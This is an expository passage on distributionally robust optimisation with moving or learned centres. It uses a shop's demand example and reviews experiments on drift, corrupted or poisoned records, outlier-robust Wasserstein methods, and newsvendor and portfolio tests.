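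An inexact equation limits how old an observation can be and still be useful. Boskos and colleagues bound the error in carrying one observation forward over a time $t$ by $K(e^{Lt}-1)$, where $K$ and $L$ depend on the system and on the accuracy of the calculation. With $K=1$ and $L=0.1$, the bound is 1.7 after 10 units of time and 147 after 50. They add an average of these errors to the radius and prove that, when observations are frequent enough, including older observations at first reduces the radius, though this improvement is guaranteed only up to a finite number of observations. The same analysis covers bounded disturbances that the equation leaves out.

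The shop can do something similar if it knows the trend. If mean demand rises by exactly 1 per period, it can add 1 to each record for every period of its age. A hundred adjusted records then give a radius of 3.9, compared with 17.3 for the window. If the shop knows the trend only to within 0.1 per period, the earlier formula with $v=0.1$ gives a best window of about 54 periods and a radius of about 8.

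The method can also work with incomplete observations. Two observations of the particle's position are enough to calculate its velocity, and Boskos and colleagues give conditions under which a linear system allows this kind of reconstruction. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2021), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, extend the approach to noisy measurements and study how much the noise enlarges the ball.

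### Updating only the radius

A method can adapt to changing conditions without moving the centre. If the shop uses a type-1 ball and demand has no upper limit, such a method would change the certificate without changing the shop's order.

Guo tested three ways of calibrating a ball over a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps, which included both an abrupt and a gradual change.

| Calibration | Steps at which the ball appeared to contain the target | Observations needed to recover from the abrupt change |
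|---|---|---|
| Fixed split conformal rule | 59.3% | Did not recover |
| Exponentially weighted | 94.7% | 292 |
| Adaptive controller | 94.9% | 123 |

Both successful methods adapted the radius, enlarging it after the abrupt change and reducing it as conditions settled. The preprint describes no update of the centre in response to the change. The adaptive method draws on work by Gibbs and Candès, whose standard procedure raises the level of caution slightly after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. At a 95% target, a miss moves the setting 19 times as far as a success, so the adjustments cancel out when one step in twenty is a miss.

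The experiment is therefore good evidence for recalibrating the radius, but it doesn't show that a moving centre would have improved coverage or lowered costs. The percentages come from one dependent sequence and an approximate distance, so the difference between 94.7% and 94.9% means little. The simulation can also check at each step whether the ball contains the target, which a real shop cannot do.

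Guo's test on real portfolios shows how hard calibration becomes when conditions keep changing. Guo fitted each month's model to the previous 756 trading days and had only 12 earlier tasks for calibration. A finite 95% radius needs at least 19, so the corrected versions of the method could not be used.

### An experiment with different weights

Keehan and colleagues varied the centre in a newsvendor simulation. Each of 1,000 consumers buys one unit of one product or nothing. The purchase probabilities follow a random walk, and $\delta$ is the most a product's probability can change in one period. In 1%, 5% or 10% of periods, depending on the run, a second, more unusual set of probabilities applies. Each leftover unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs between 3 and 9.

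They compared four methods over 3,000 simulations:

- the ordinary decision based on equally weighted records;
- the ordinary decision based on exponentially weighted records;
- a type-2 Wasserstein ball around records with weights chosen by their theory;
- an intersection of balls around the individual observations.

Each method had 100 periods of data. It chose its settings using its orders in the last 30 periods, then placed one more order for evaluation.

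The first two methods have no ball, so the difference between them comes from the weights alone. With one product and little drift, equal weights gave the lowest cost of all four methods. Exponential smoothing reproduces equal weights when $\alpha$ is zero, but it did slightly worse because the tuning did not always select zero. As drift increased, equal weights became much more expensive than smoothing.

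The weighted ball always had a lower cost than the intersection, and it had the lowest cost of all the methods once drift was at least moderate. With ten products, it cost about 11% less than smoothing at $\delta=0.05$ and about 15% less at $\delta=0.1$. Those savings reflect both its different weights and its positive radius, which affects the order under the type-2 distance. The comparison did not include a ball around equally weighted records, which would have helped to separate the two effects. Replacing the theoretical weights with triangular ones made no difference beyond the standard error, so the exact shape of the weights mattered little here.

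All four centres changed as data arrived. Even the equally weighted one included each new observation, so a centre frozen at an early date would probably have done worse than equal weights under strong drift.

### Transition models as centres

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and each action affects the state it will face next. The uncertain distribution is then a transition model, which gives the probabilities of the next state for every state $s$ and action $a$. A simulator often supplies the centre because trying actions on real equipment is slow or dangerous. The usual robust method puts a separate ball $\mathcal P(s,a)$ around each of these distributions and solves

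$$V(s)=\min_a\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\big\{\text{cost}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim Q}[V(s')]\big\},$$

where $\gamma<1$ discounts future costs. If every ball contains the true transition distribution, the earlier coverage argument applies at each step, and $V(s)$ is a valid upper bound on the expected total cost.

Small errors in the centre can add up over a sequence of actions. Suppose a robot drops its load with probability 1% per step in the simulator and 3% in reality. Its chance of completing 20 steps without a drop is 82% in the simulator but only 54% in reality. Re-estimating the centre from real operation would correct this, but measuring a 3% probability to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 real steps.

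The agent also collects data only on the actions it takes. If it takes an action once every 50 periods, conditions drift 50 times as far between observations as they would if it took the action every period. By the cube-root rule above, the radius then has to be about 3.7 times as large. If a cautious policy avoids an action altogether, the centre for that action stays at the simulator's estimate, and the ball around it has to keep growing for as long as conditions keep drifting.

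## When the data that move the centre are corrupted

An adaptive centre is less trustworthy when the data that move it contain errors. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the observations are wrong by a distance $D$, all in the same direction. These errors move the centre by exactly $qD$ in type-1 Wasserstein distance. The shift is at most $qD$ because moving only those observations back to their true values is a transport plan with an average distance of $qD$. It is at least $qD$ because the means with and without the errors differ by $qD$, and no transport plan can change a mean by more than the average distance it moves the mass.

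Suppose one of the shop's 25 summer records reads 1,000 instead of 120. Then $q=0.04$ and $D=880$, so the centre moves by about 35, while the 95% radius is only 7.8. Under the type-2 distance, the same error moves an empirical centre by about 170.

If the records have unequal weights, $q$ is the total weight of the false ones. In a window of 12 periods, the same error moves the mean by 73 until the false record drops out of the window. Exponential smoothing with the same effective sample size moves the mean by 135 at first, and the effect then fades. Among 1,000 equally weighted old records, the error would move the mean by less than 1. A centre that adapts quickly must give each new record a large weight, which also makes it more sensitive to false records.

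### One false record and the order

Suppose the sample mean would have been 120 without the error. A shop that centres the ball on a normal distribution with the sample mean and a known standard deviation of 20 now orders 172 instead of 137, and its expected cost rises from 28 to 52 a day. If the shop also estimates the standard deviation from the sample, the false record inflates that estimate too, and the order reaches about 300, at a cost of about 180 a day.

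An empirical centre moves just as far, but the order hardly changes. The order is the 0.8 quantile of the 25 records, which is the 20th smallest. Raising one record to 1,000 can at most move the order to the next record up, which is about 3 units higher on average. But with five false records of 1,000, the order is the highest genuine record, typically about 157, and with six it is 1,000.

The effect on the certificate is the reverse. With the empirical centre, the false record adds about 137 to both the average recorded cost and the certificate, which might prompt someone to check the file. With the normal centre and a known standard deviation, the certificate stays at 59 because it doesn't depend on the mean. Enlarging the radius to $35+7.8\approx43$ would restore coverage and raise the certificate to 200, but the shop would still order 172.

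### Honest outliers, faulty records and poisoning

A recorded demand of 1,000 may be real, for instance because a festival filled the street. If festivals can happen again, such days belong to the target distribution, and deleting the record makes the centre worse.

A recording error carries no such information. Random errors partly cancel, but systematic ones do not. If a broken till records zero on six of the 25 days, the estimated mean falls by about 29, and the normal centre gives an order of 108. That order costs about 65 a day, more than the certificate of 59.

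An attacker can choose errors that do damage without looking odd. Adding 39 to each of five ordinary records moves the mean by 7.8, which uses up the whole radius, and most of the altered values would pass for busy summer days. An attacker could also raise the reported demand by 1 unit per period, and a shop that allows for that much drift would accept the increase as normal.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) separates corruption of the training data from a shift between the clean and test distributions. It argues that an ambiguity set specified without inspecting the training data is best suited to errors that arise after the decision. For example, a ball that allows for a change in demand does not necessarily allow for false records.

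### Worst-case training and outliers

Protecting against a bad distribution can give outliers more influence. Suppose the shop minimises the average cost over the worst tenth of its records, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). A tenth of 25 records is 2.5, so the false record can have 40% of the weight instead of 4%. The order then rises from about 145 to about 818, even though the centre is the same empirical distribution, whose 0.8 quantile hardly moved.

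KL balls have a similar problem. If 4% of the centre's mass is false and the rest follows the target distribution, the target's KL divergence from the centre is at most $\ln(1/0.96)\approx0.041$, however extreme the false values are. A ball of this small radius therefore contains the target, but it also contains distributions that give the false values about 11% probability. The worst case tends to be one of these distributions when the false values produce large losses.

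*Contextures* (2025) shows the effect on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending by criminal defendants. During training, accuracy jumped up and down under two worst-case methods but was stable under ordinary training. Removing likely outliers made a large difference to both worst-case methods.

*DORO* (2021), by Zhai and colleagues, sets aside a small share of the highest-loss examples at each training step and applies the worst-case criterion to the rest. In the COMPAS experiment, this method performed better and more stably than the unmodified methods on the original data. Unlike cleaning the data once beforehand, it also works when records arrive one after another, as they do for a moving centre. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to an ambiguity-averse method that does not optimise for a strict worst case, because that method also tends to overemphasise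 outliers.

These filters assume that the most costly records are the false ones. In the shop's original ten days, the most costly record for an order of 100 is the one day with demand 120. Dropping it lowers the average recorded cost from 14 to 6.7. If that record is genuine, the shop would underestimate its average cost by about half.

### Allowing for a false share of the data

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, build the corruption into the ambiguity set. They assume that the data differ from the true distribution by a Wasserstein shift of limited size and by arbitrary changes to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass. They accordingly measure distance as

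$$W^{\varepsilon}(\hat P,Q)=\min_{P'}\,W(P',Q),$$

where $P'$ runs over all distributions that differ from $\hat P$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their mass.

A ball in this distance is too large on its own, because a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass can lie anywhere, which makes the worst-case cost infinite if demand has no upper limit. Nietert and colleagues therefore also limit how spread out the clean distribution can be. If the shop knows that demand has mean 120 and a standard deviation of at most 20, a demand of 1,000 has a probability of at most $20^2/880^2$, or about 0.05%. No distribution in the set can then give the false record its full 4% probability, and removing the record uses the whole allowance if $\varepsilon=0.04$.

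In practice the shop doesn't know the mean, so the version that Nietert and colleagues solve measures the spread around a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values. In the shop's case, the limit on spread largely determines the order and the certificate. If the trimmed mean is within 8 of the true mean, demand's root-mean-square distance from the trimmed mean is at most $\sqrt{20^2+8^2}\approx21.5$. Protecting against every distribution within that limit gives an order 16 above the trimmed mean and a certificate of 43.

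The same limit also excludes real surges. If one day in a hundred brought 2,000 extra customers, the mean squared distance would be about 100 times the limit. By using this limit to guard against false surges, the shop loses some protection against real ones.

For a loss of limited slope, Nietert and colleagues prove a regret bound whose contamination term grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the standard deviation, however extreme the false values are. With the constants in their proof, a 4% false share adds about 49 to the distance that multiplies the slope in the shop's bound. This is more than the 35 by which the false record moved the centre, but it would still be 49 if that record were a million. More data does not reduce this term if the false share stays at 4%. They also prove that, in general, no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

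The method also needs outside information. To match the bound without knowing every setting in advance, the user must know roughly how large the Wasserstein shift is and either the false share or the spread of the clean data. Knowing only upper limits on all three gives a weaker guarantee.

### Cleaning the centre first

The shop could instead clean the data, move the centre and draw an ordinary ball around it. Nietert and colleagues show that this can achieve the same regret bound if the new centre is the plausible clean distribution closest to the data in the distance $W^\varepsilon$, but they know of no efficient way to find this centre from a finite sample.

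A practical substitute is iterative filtering, which repeatedly reduces the weight of points that contribute most to the variance in the most spread-out direction. With $d$ uncertain quantities, the filtered centre's error can include the ordinary Wasserstein shift multiplied by about $\sqrt d$. This factor is about ten for 100 products, but the disadvantage disappears for a single product. The filter can reach its limit on how much weight it removes by treating a few large errors in one direction, leaving noise that is modest in each direction but large in total.

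In their main regression test, Nietert and colleagues corrupted 10% of the records by multiplying the features by 8 and the outcomes by −64, which reversed the relationship between them. The outlier-robust method had low excess error when it allowed for 10% or 20% corruption, but not when it allowed for none, so overestimating the corrupted share did little harm in this test. They chose the corruption so that the error of the standard Wasserstein method would grow without limit as the scaling factor increased, so the test provides little evidence about milder recording errors. In a 2024 follow-up, *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, they studied how to learn the distribution itself from corrupted data.

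*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* replaces the average recorded cost with a median of means. For example, the shop could split its 25 records into five blocks, average the cost in each and take the median of the five averages. One false record can distort only one block's average. The estimate's error still shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ when a constant share of the records are outliers, provided there are enough blocks. The method does not need a corrected centre in the usual sense, because the median may not be the expected cost under any single distribution.

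### Noisy target images

Corrupted features can move a centre even when the data include no outcomes. In the new town from the earlier example, half the days are hot, and importance weighting gives an order of 120. If a faulty thermometer records some hot days as mild, so that only 30% of days appear hot, the order falls to 100 and the expected cost rises from 16.5 to 21.5.

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar tested their doubly-anchored method on noisy features by using it to tell pullovers from coats in Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small clothing images. The source had 12,000 labelled images, and the target had 2,000 other, unlabelled ones. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every pixel of the target images, where brightness ran from 0 to 1, and redrew the noise 100 times. A neural network trained on the source compressed each image to ten numbers. The classifier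 then averaged the labels of similar source images, giving more weight to kinds of images that appeared more common in the target.

They compared pairings of KL and squared Hellinger distance at the two centres. The pairing determines how strongly an apparent difference in frequency affects the weights. Suppose one kind of image appears 100 times as common in the target as in the source. With the balance parameter $\alpha$ at 0.9, its weight relative to a kind equally common in both is 63 with KL at both centres, 83 with Hellinger at both, and 26 with KL at the source and Hellinger at the target. At $\alpha=0.5$, the KL/KL and KL/Hellinger weights are almost the same, at 10 and 11.

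Without adaptation, the classifier correctly labelled 85.5% of the clean target images and 76.4% of the noisy ones. Weights based only on apparent frequency did not improve accuracy under any pairing. Accuracy was generally higher when the weights stayed closer to the source, and at some settings close to full importance weighting, the classifier labelled nearly every image a pullover.

Weights that also emphasised images with a high estimated loss did better. The best pairing, KL/Hellinger, reached 77.8% on the noisy images, recovering 1.4 of the 9.1 percentage points lost to noise. KL/KL reached 75.8%, slightly below the result without adaptation. The standard deviations across noise draws were about half a percentage point.

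This is weak evidence for the KL/Hellinger pairing. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar chose the loss settings with some knowledge of the benchmark results, and they describe the experiment as a stress test outside their theoretical guarantees. The experiment also does not test poisoning, because the classifier was both adapted to and scored on the noisy images. A poisoning test would adapt the classifier to corrupted images and then score it on clean ones, where the unadapted classifier already scores 85.5%.

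### Keeping a second, fixed centre

The shop could keep its winter centre as a check on the summer data. With the false record, the summer mean is about 155, so the two centres are 55 apart. The balls have radii of 20 and 7.8, so they do not overlap. This reveals a problem but does not determine how much the shop should order. If false records instead lowered the summer mean to 100, the balls would overlap completely and the shop would order 117, as if demand had never risen.

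The table compares two ways of combining the centres. One uses a normal distribution halfway between them. The other follows the summer mean but never moves more than 20 from the winter mean. The entries are expected daily costs, calculated without ordinary sampling error. The false record is 880 too high.

| Centre | Demand up 20, correct records | Demand up 40, correct records | No change, one false record | Demand up 20, one false record |
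|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 45 | 99 | 28 | 45 |
| Summer | 28 | 28 | 52 | 52 |
| Halfway | 32 | 45 | 36 | 30 |
| Summer, at most 20 from winter | 28 | 45 | 38 | 28 |

Both combinations limit the damage from the false record, but they cost 17 a day more than the summer centre when demand really rises by 40. The capped centre costs nothing extra as long as the real change stays within the cap. If an attacker adds 1 unit per period, the capped centre stops after moving by 20, whereas a moving window alone would keep moving. This works only if the shop has checked the winter records, the attacker cannot alter them, and the cap does not come from the summer data.

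## Whether a closer centre leads to better decisions

The usual case for an adaptive centre rests on four premises:

1. The learned centre is closer to the target distribution than the training records are.
2. The shop can put a reliable bound on the remaining distance.
3. A lower bound allows a smaller radius.
4. A smaller radius gives a better decision.

Guo's August 2026 preprint provides the most direct test of whether a closer centre leads to better decisions, using simulations that measure distance, coverage and regret separately. In its controlled tests, learned centres never lowered average regret, even where coverage improved.

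### Closeness depends on the model

Guo's newsvendor has the same costs as the shop. Demand follows one of five kinds of distribution: normal, log-normal, Student-t (bell-shaped with heavier tails), a mixture, or a contaminated distribution. Each task has one of five sample sizes, between 20 and 500 records. Each combination of distribution and sample size has 1,000 test tasks, for a total of 25,000.

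Across the five kinds of demand, the average distance from the true distribution to a fitted mixture of normal distributions fell from 6.9 with 20 records to 1.5 with 500. The distance fell only from 9.2 to 7.1 for a fitted normal distribution, and from 8.5 to 5.8 for a fitted Student-t. More data helped the mixture most because the simpler models soon came close to their misspecification floors, the distances that remain even with unlimited data because the model has the wrong form.

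The solver then replaces the fitted model with scenarios, which adds another error. At a fixed radius, the ball contained the target in 87.5% of tasks with one scenario per record and in 94.2% with ten, still slightly below the intended 95%.

A closer centre can also give a worse order. The Wasserstein distance adds up errors over the whole distribution, but the newsvendor's order depends only on the 0.8 quantile. Suppose summer demand is normal with mean 120 and standard deviation 20. A centre that is 10 too low at every quantile is at distance 10 from the target, and its order of 127 costs about 4 a day more than the best order. A centre that is correct for the busier half of days but 40 too low for the quieter half is at distance 20, yet it gives the best order.

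### Coverage on average and in particular cases

The table shows Guo's main results for the newsvendor and a simulated portfolio problem. The target coverage was 95% for all methods. The learned radius comes from a model that predicts each centre's error, and the calibrated version adds the split conformal correction.

| Centre and radius | Newsvendor coverage | Mean radius | Mean regret | Portfolio coverage | Mean radius | Mean regret |
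|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 | 0% | 0.029 | 0.00329 |
| Learned centre, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 80.9% | 0.130 | 0.00329 |
| Learned centre, calibrated radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 95.3% | 0.138 | 0.00329 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 | 100% | 1.119 | 0.00329 |

Calibration raised coverage by 14 percentage points in the portfolio problem but changed almost nothing in the newsvendor problem, where the learned radius had already reached its target. The portfolio percentages are less trustworthy than the newsvendor ones because they rely on the same approximate distance as Guo's contextual test.

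The 95.5% coverage is an average over all the newsvendor tasks. Across the 25 combinations of demand and sample size, coverage ranged from 84.4% to 98.3%, and it was clearly below 95% for several combinations of contaminated demand and few records. The guarantee holds for a task drawn at random from the mix, so a shop that knows its record is short and contains outliers cannot expect the average to apply to it.

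### The radius did not shrink

In the newsvendor problem, the calibrated radius around the learned centre averaged 10.0, compared with 6.5 around the records. Part of the increase was needed for higher coverage, since the bootstrap radius had missed its coverage target. But a gain of 4 points in coverage would not usually need a radius about 50% larger, so the learned centre was probably further from the target distribution in many tasks. In the portfolio problem, the calibrated radius was nearly five times the bootstrap radius.

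The calibrated radius was 63% smaller than the fixed one in the newsvendor problem and 88% smaller in the portfolio problem. But the fixed radius was deliberately conservative, and any rule that adjusts to the difficulty of the task has an advantage over it. A reported reduction in radius therefore means little unless the coverage and the choice of baseline are reported with it.

### Why the newsvendor's regret came from the centre

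The three rows with a learned centre have the same newsvendor regret, although their radii range from 10.0 to 26.6. Guo uses a type-1 ball and puts no limit on demand, so the radius cannot change the order quantity, just as in the shop example. The extra regret of 0.54 must therefore come from the centre.

Guo also compared the mixture of normals with the records task by task. Calibrating around the mixture raised coverage by 3.0 percentage points and regret by 0.60 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.70).

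The records probably did well for two reasons. Some tasks had hundreds of records, enough to estimate the 0.8 quantile quite precisely without assuming a shape for the distribution. Outliers hardly affect an empirical quantile, but they can pull a fitted curve away from most of the data, as the shop's false record of 1,000 did.

None of this contradicts the regret bounds, which held every time Guo checked them, more than a million times in these simulations. They are upper bounds, so a centre with a smaller bound can still have higher regret.

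### A portfolio that the radius could have changed

The simulated portfolio problem should be a better test because the radius can affect the decision. The investor uses 25 records to divide money among five assets, aiming to minimise the expected loss plus the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. Guo ran 1,000 tasks for each of four kinds of return distribution.

Coverage rose from 0% with the records and bootstrap radius to 95.3% with the calibrated learned centre, but regret differed between the two by about one millionth, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The certificate was valid in every task for all four methods, including the one whose ball never appeared to contain the target.

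The form of the penalty suggests why the decisions barely differed. The expected loss has a slope of 1 in the portfolio's return, and the average over the worst tenth adds a slope of up to 10. Guo's ground cost adds up the changes in the individual returns, so the worst case concentrates on the largest holding. The ball therefore adds

$$11\,r\,\max_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the share of the money in asset $i$. Equal shares make this penalty as small as possible. Even at the bootstrap radius of 0.029, raising one share by a tenth of the portfolio adds about 0.032, which is ten times the average regret. All four methods probably held nearly equal shares, so neither the centre nor the radius had much influence.

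A smaller radius can improve a decision only if it is small enough for the information in the centre to affect that decision. These radii were probably all too large for that. The experiment doesn't show how good the decisions would have been with a much smaller radius around either centre.

### Real portfolios from 2007 to 2025

Guo repeated the portfolio test on market data from December 2007 to December 2025, rebalancing monthly for 216 months. The test used two sets of assets, one of 49 American industries and one of ten exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, property and gold. The table gives annual returns after trading costs of 0.1%. The certificate columns show the share of months in which the certificate passed a practical check.

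| Method | Industries: certificate | Return | Volatility | Funds: certificate | Return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | none | 10.3% | 21.0% | none | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Records, bootstrap radius | 80.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 91.7% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 88.4% | 10.4% | 20.2% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| Normal centre, learned radius | 87.5% | 10.4% | 20.1% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
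| Normal centre, learned radius with safety margin | 91.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 98.6% | 5.5% | 9.4% |

The safety margin changes the radius but not the normal centre. It moved both portfolios closer to equal weights, and their volatility rose. With the funds, the largest fall from a previous peak increased from 24% to 28%, compared with 20% for the records. The penalty is the same for a large holding of short-term government bonds as for an equally large holding of emerging-market shares, so adding protection against the ball's worst case reduced the holdings of the safest assets.

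Equal shares also did badly in bad periods. In the financial crisis, the version with the safety margin lost money at an annualised rate of 60% with the industries and 26% with the funds.

The difference between the records and the learned centres is harder to attribute, because the radius changed along with the centre. The records gave a much less volatile portfolio of funds with about the same return, but Guo did not test them with the larger radii. The returns are also uncertain. For the version with the safety margin, the 95% interval is 1% to 21% a year for the industries and 1% to 10% for the funds. Guo found no evidence that any method had a better return.

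Nobody observes the true distribution of returns in a given month, so Guo used the returns of a later 21-day block as the target instead. The ball around the records never contained this target, while the version with the safety margin contained it 94% of the time for the industries and 95% for the funds. But 21 days of returns on 49 industries would lie far from almost any centre even if the market had not changed, so the ball around the records may have missed the target mostly because of noise in the short sample.

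### A learned radius around a learned centre

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026), a preprint from July, separated the two effects better by testing several radii around one learned centre. In its setup, an investor divides money among 20 large American companies each day. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, uses data from the previous 63 days to produce seven scenarios for the next day's returns. These scenarios form the centre, and a second network sets the radius according to market conditions.

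The portfolio maximises the predicted return minus $r\lVert w\rVert_2$, a risk penalty and trading costs, where $w$ lists the fraction of the money invested in each company. The norm $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is smallest when all the fractions are equal, so a larger radius $r$ spreads the money more evenly. Guo trained the model on 1,129 days, chose its settings on the next 410 and tested it on the last 515, ending in June 2026.

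| Centre | Radius | Mean radius | Annual return | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | None | – | 6.9% | 2.18% |
| Past returns | Fixed | 7.9 | 4.6% | 2.12% |
| Learned | None | 0 | −25.2% | 4.74% |
| Learned | Learned without calibration | 1.0 | −10.6% | 3.53% |
| Learned | Learned | 24.3 | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Learned | Fixed | 35.4 | 27.5% | 2.66% |

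With the learned centre, the return increased with the mean radius. Without a ball around the centre, the optimiser relied too heavily on noisy forecasts and lost a quarter of the money per year. This contradicts the premise that a smaller radius gives a better decision, since the learned centre was useful only with a large radius.

Letting the radius vary added little. The learned radius was 31% smaller on average than the fixed one, and its return was 1.2 percentage points lower. It earned more than the fixed radius on days when it was relatively high (an annual rate of 30.2% against 28.5%) and less on days when it was relatively low (23.2% against 26.8%). Part of the reduction in radius came from weaker protection, since measured coverage was 75.5% against a target of 90%.

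The learned centre's advantage over past returns cannot be credited to the centre alone, because the two methods also used different radii. Guo did not test past returns with a radius of 35, or the learned centre with a radius of 7.9. The scale of the radii is also unclear. The network learns them from standardised forecast errors, and in the formula as written, a radius of 24 would outweigh any plausible daily return and force equal shares. The program must therefore rescale the radii.

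Forecast accuracy was a poor guide to decision quality in this study too. Guo compared five versions of the transformer on the 410 validation days, and the version that produced the best decisions had the largest forecast error.

The test covers one group of companies over about two years, and Guo gives no confidence intervals. At 19% volatility, an annual return estimated from two years of data has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The collapse without a ball is large enough to take seriously, but the 1.2-point gap between the fixed and learned radii is too small.

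### When the relation between features and outcomes changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied shifts that occur in real census and traffic records, rather than simulated shifts chosen by the researcher. In one task, a model trained on data from one state predicts whether people in another state earn more than $50,000. They compared 22 methods on seven pairs of source and target populations, with more than 86,000 model configurations in total.

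A larger collection included 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In at least 80% of these, most of the fall came from a change in the relation between features and outcomes. Covariate shift, the assumption behind reweighting source records by their features, accounted for the smaller part of the fall in these pairs.

Worst-case training did not solve the problem. The results of the distributionally robust methods varied greatly with their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive but still lost much of their accuracy.

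*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) suggests why a gain is not guaranteed. Its method uses the variation within the available data as a stand-in for possible future shifts, and gives up some average performance to do better on difficult groups. If the actual shift is unlike the worst case, the method need not beat ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues found a more effective remedy in one case. A model trained in California was right for 81.7% of people there but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico. After they added a feature recording how well each person speaks English, the figures were 81.8% and 79.7%. The earlier model did not account for English ability, and the mix of abilities differed between the two places. The case is presented as an illustration and did not involve moving the centre of an ambiguity set, but it suggests that adding one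 missing feature may improve a contextual centre more than choosing a better radius would.

### Comparing centres fairly

These experiments often changed the centre along with something else. A fair comparison would give every method the same data and the same knowledge of the shift. If an adaptive method sees 25 summer records, the comparison should include a centre that uses only those records and another that merges them with the winter data. The coffee-shop experiment by Şen and colleagues did not include the first kind of centre. Li and colleagues recommend giving each method the same partial information about the shift, such as its size or direction, and converting it into that method's own setting.

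Each centre also needs its own tuned radius, because a radius that suits one centre may be far too large for another. But comparing only the tuned versions doesn't show why their results differ. Reporting each centre without a ball as well, and trying each radius rule around every centre, helps to explain the difference. In the July portfolio study, these comparisons would have shown how much of the 27.5% return depended on the transformer.

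A single setting is not enough either, since a method can look better under a shift simply because it is more cautious. In the shop's winter and summer example, a type-2 ball of radius $r$ around the winter distribution raises the order by $0.75r$. Moving the centre up by $0.75r$ and using no ball gives the same order.

| Type-2 radius around winter | Or centre moved up by | Order | Cost if demand stays the same | Cost if it rises by 20 | Cost if it falls by 20 |
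|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 117 | 28 | 45 | 38 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 124 | 30 | 34 | 45 |
| 20 | 15 | 132 | 34 | 29 | 52 |
| 26.7 | 20 | 137 | 38 | 28 | 57 |

The two methods offer the same choices between ordinary and shifted cost, and plotting one cost against the other over the full range of settings would show this. Comparing a single setting of each can make either method look better. A centre moved up by 20 saves 6 a day in summer compared with a ball of radius 10, while a ball of radius 26.7 saves the same amount compared with a centre moved up by 7.5. Li and colleagues cite a similar result that, for convex problems, robust satisficing and a Wasserstein ball give the same family of decisions as their settings vary.

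The last column shows why the tests should include shifts in more than one direction. If demand only rises in the tests, any method that orders more will appear robust.

The shift used for the final test must also play no part in choosing the settings. This is difficult because source data may be a poor guide to accuracy on the target. Liu and colleagues compared source and target accuracy across many settings. When the shift was mainly in the features, from younger to older people, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy. It explained 19% for a shift from California to Puerto Rico, and 4% for traffic accidents in California and Oregon. They also found that even a small validation sample from the target helped considerably. If one method uses such a sample, the others should have it too, and the final score should come from different target data.
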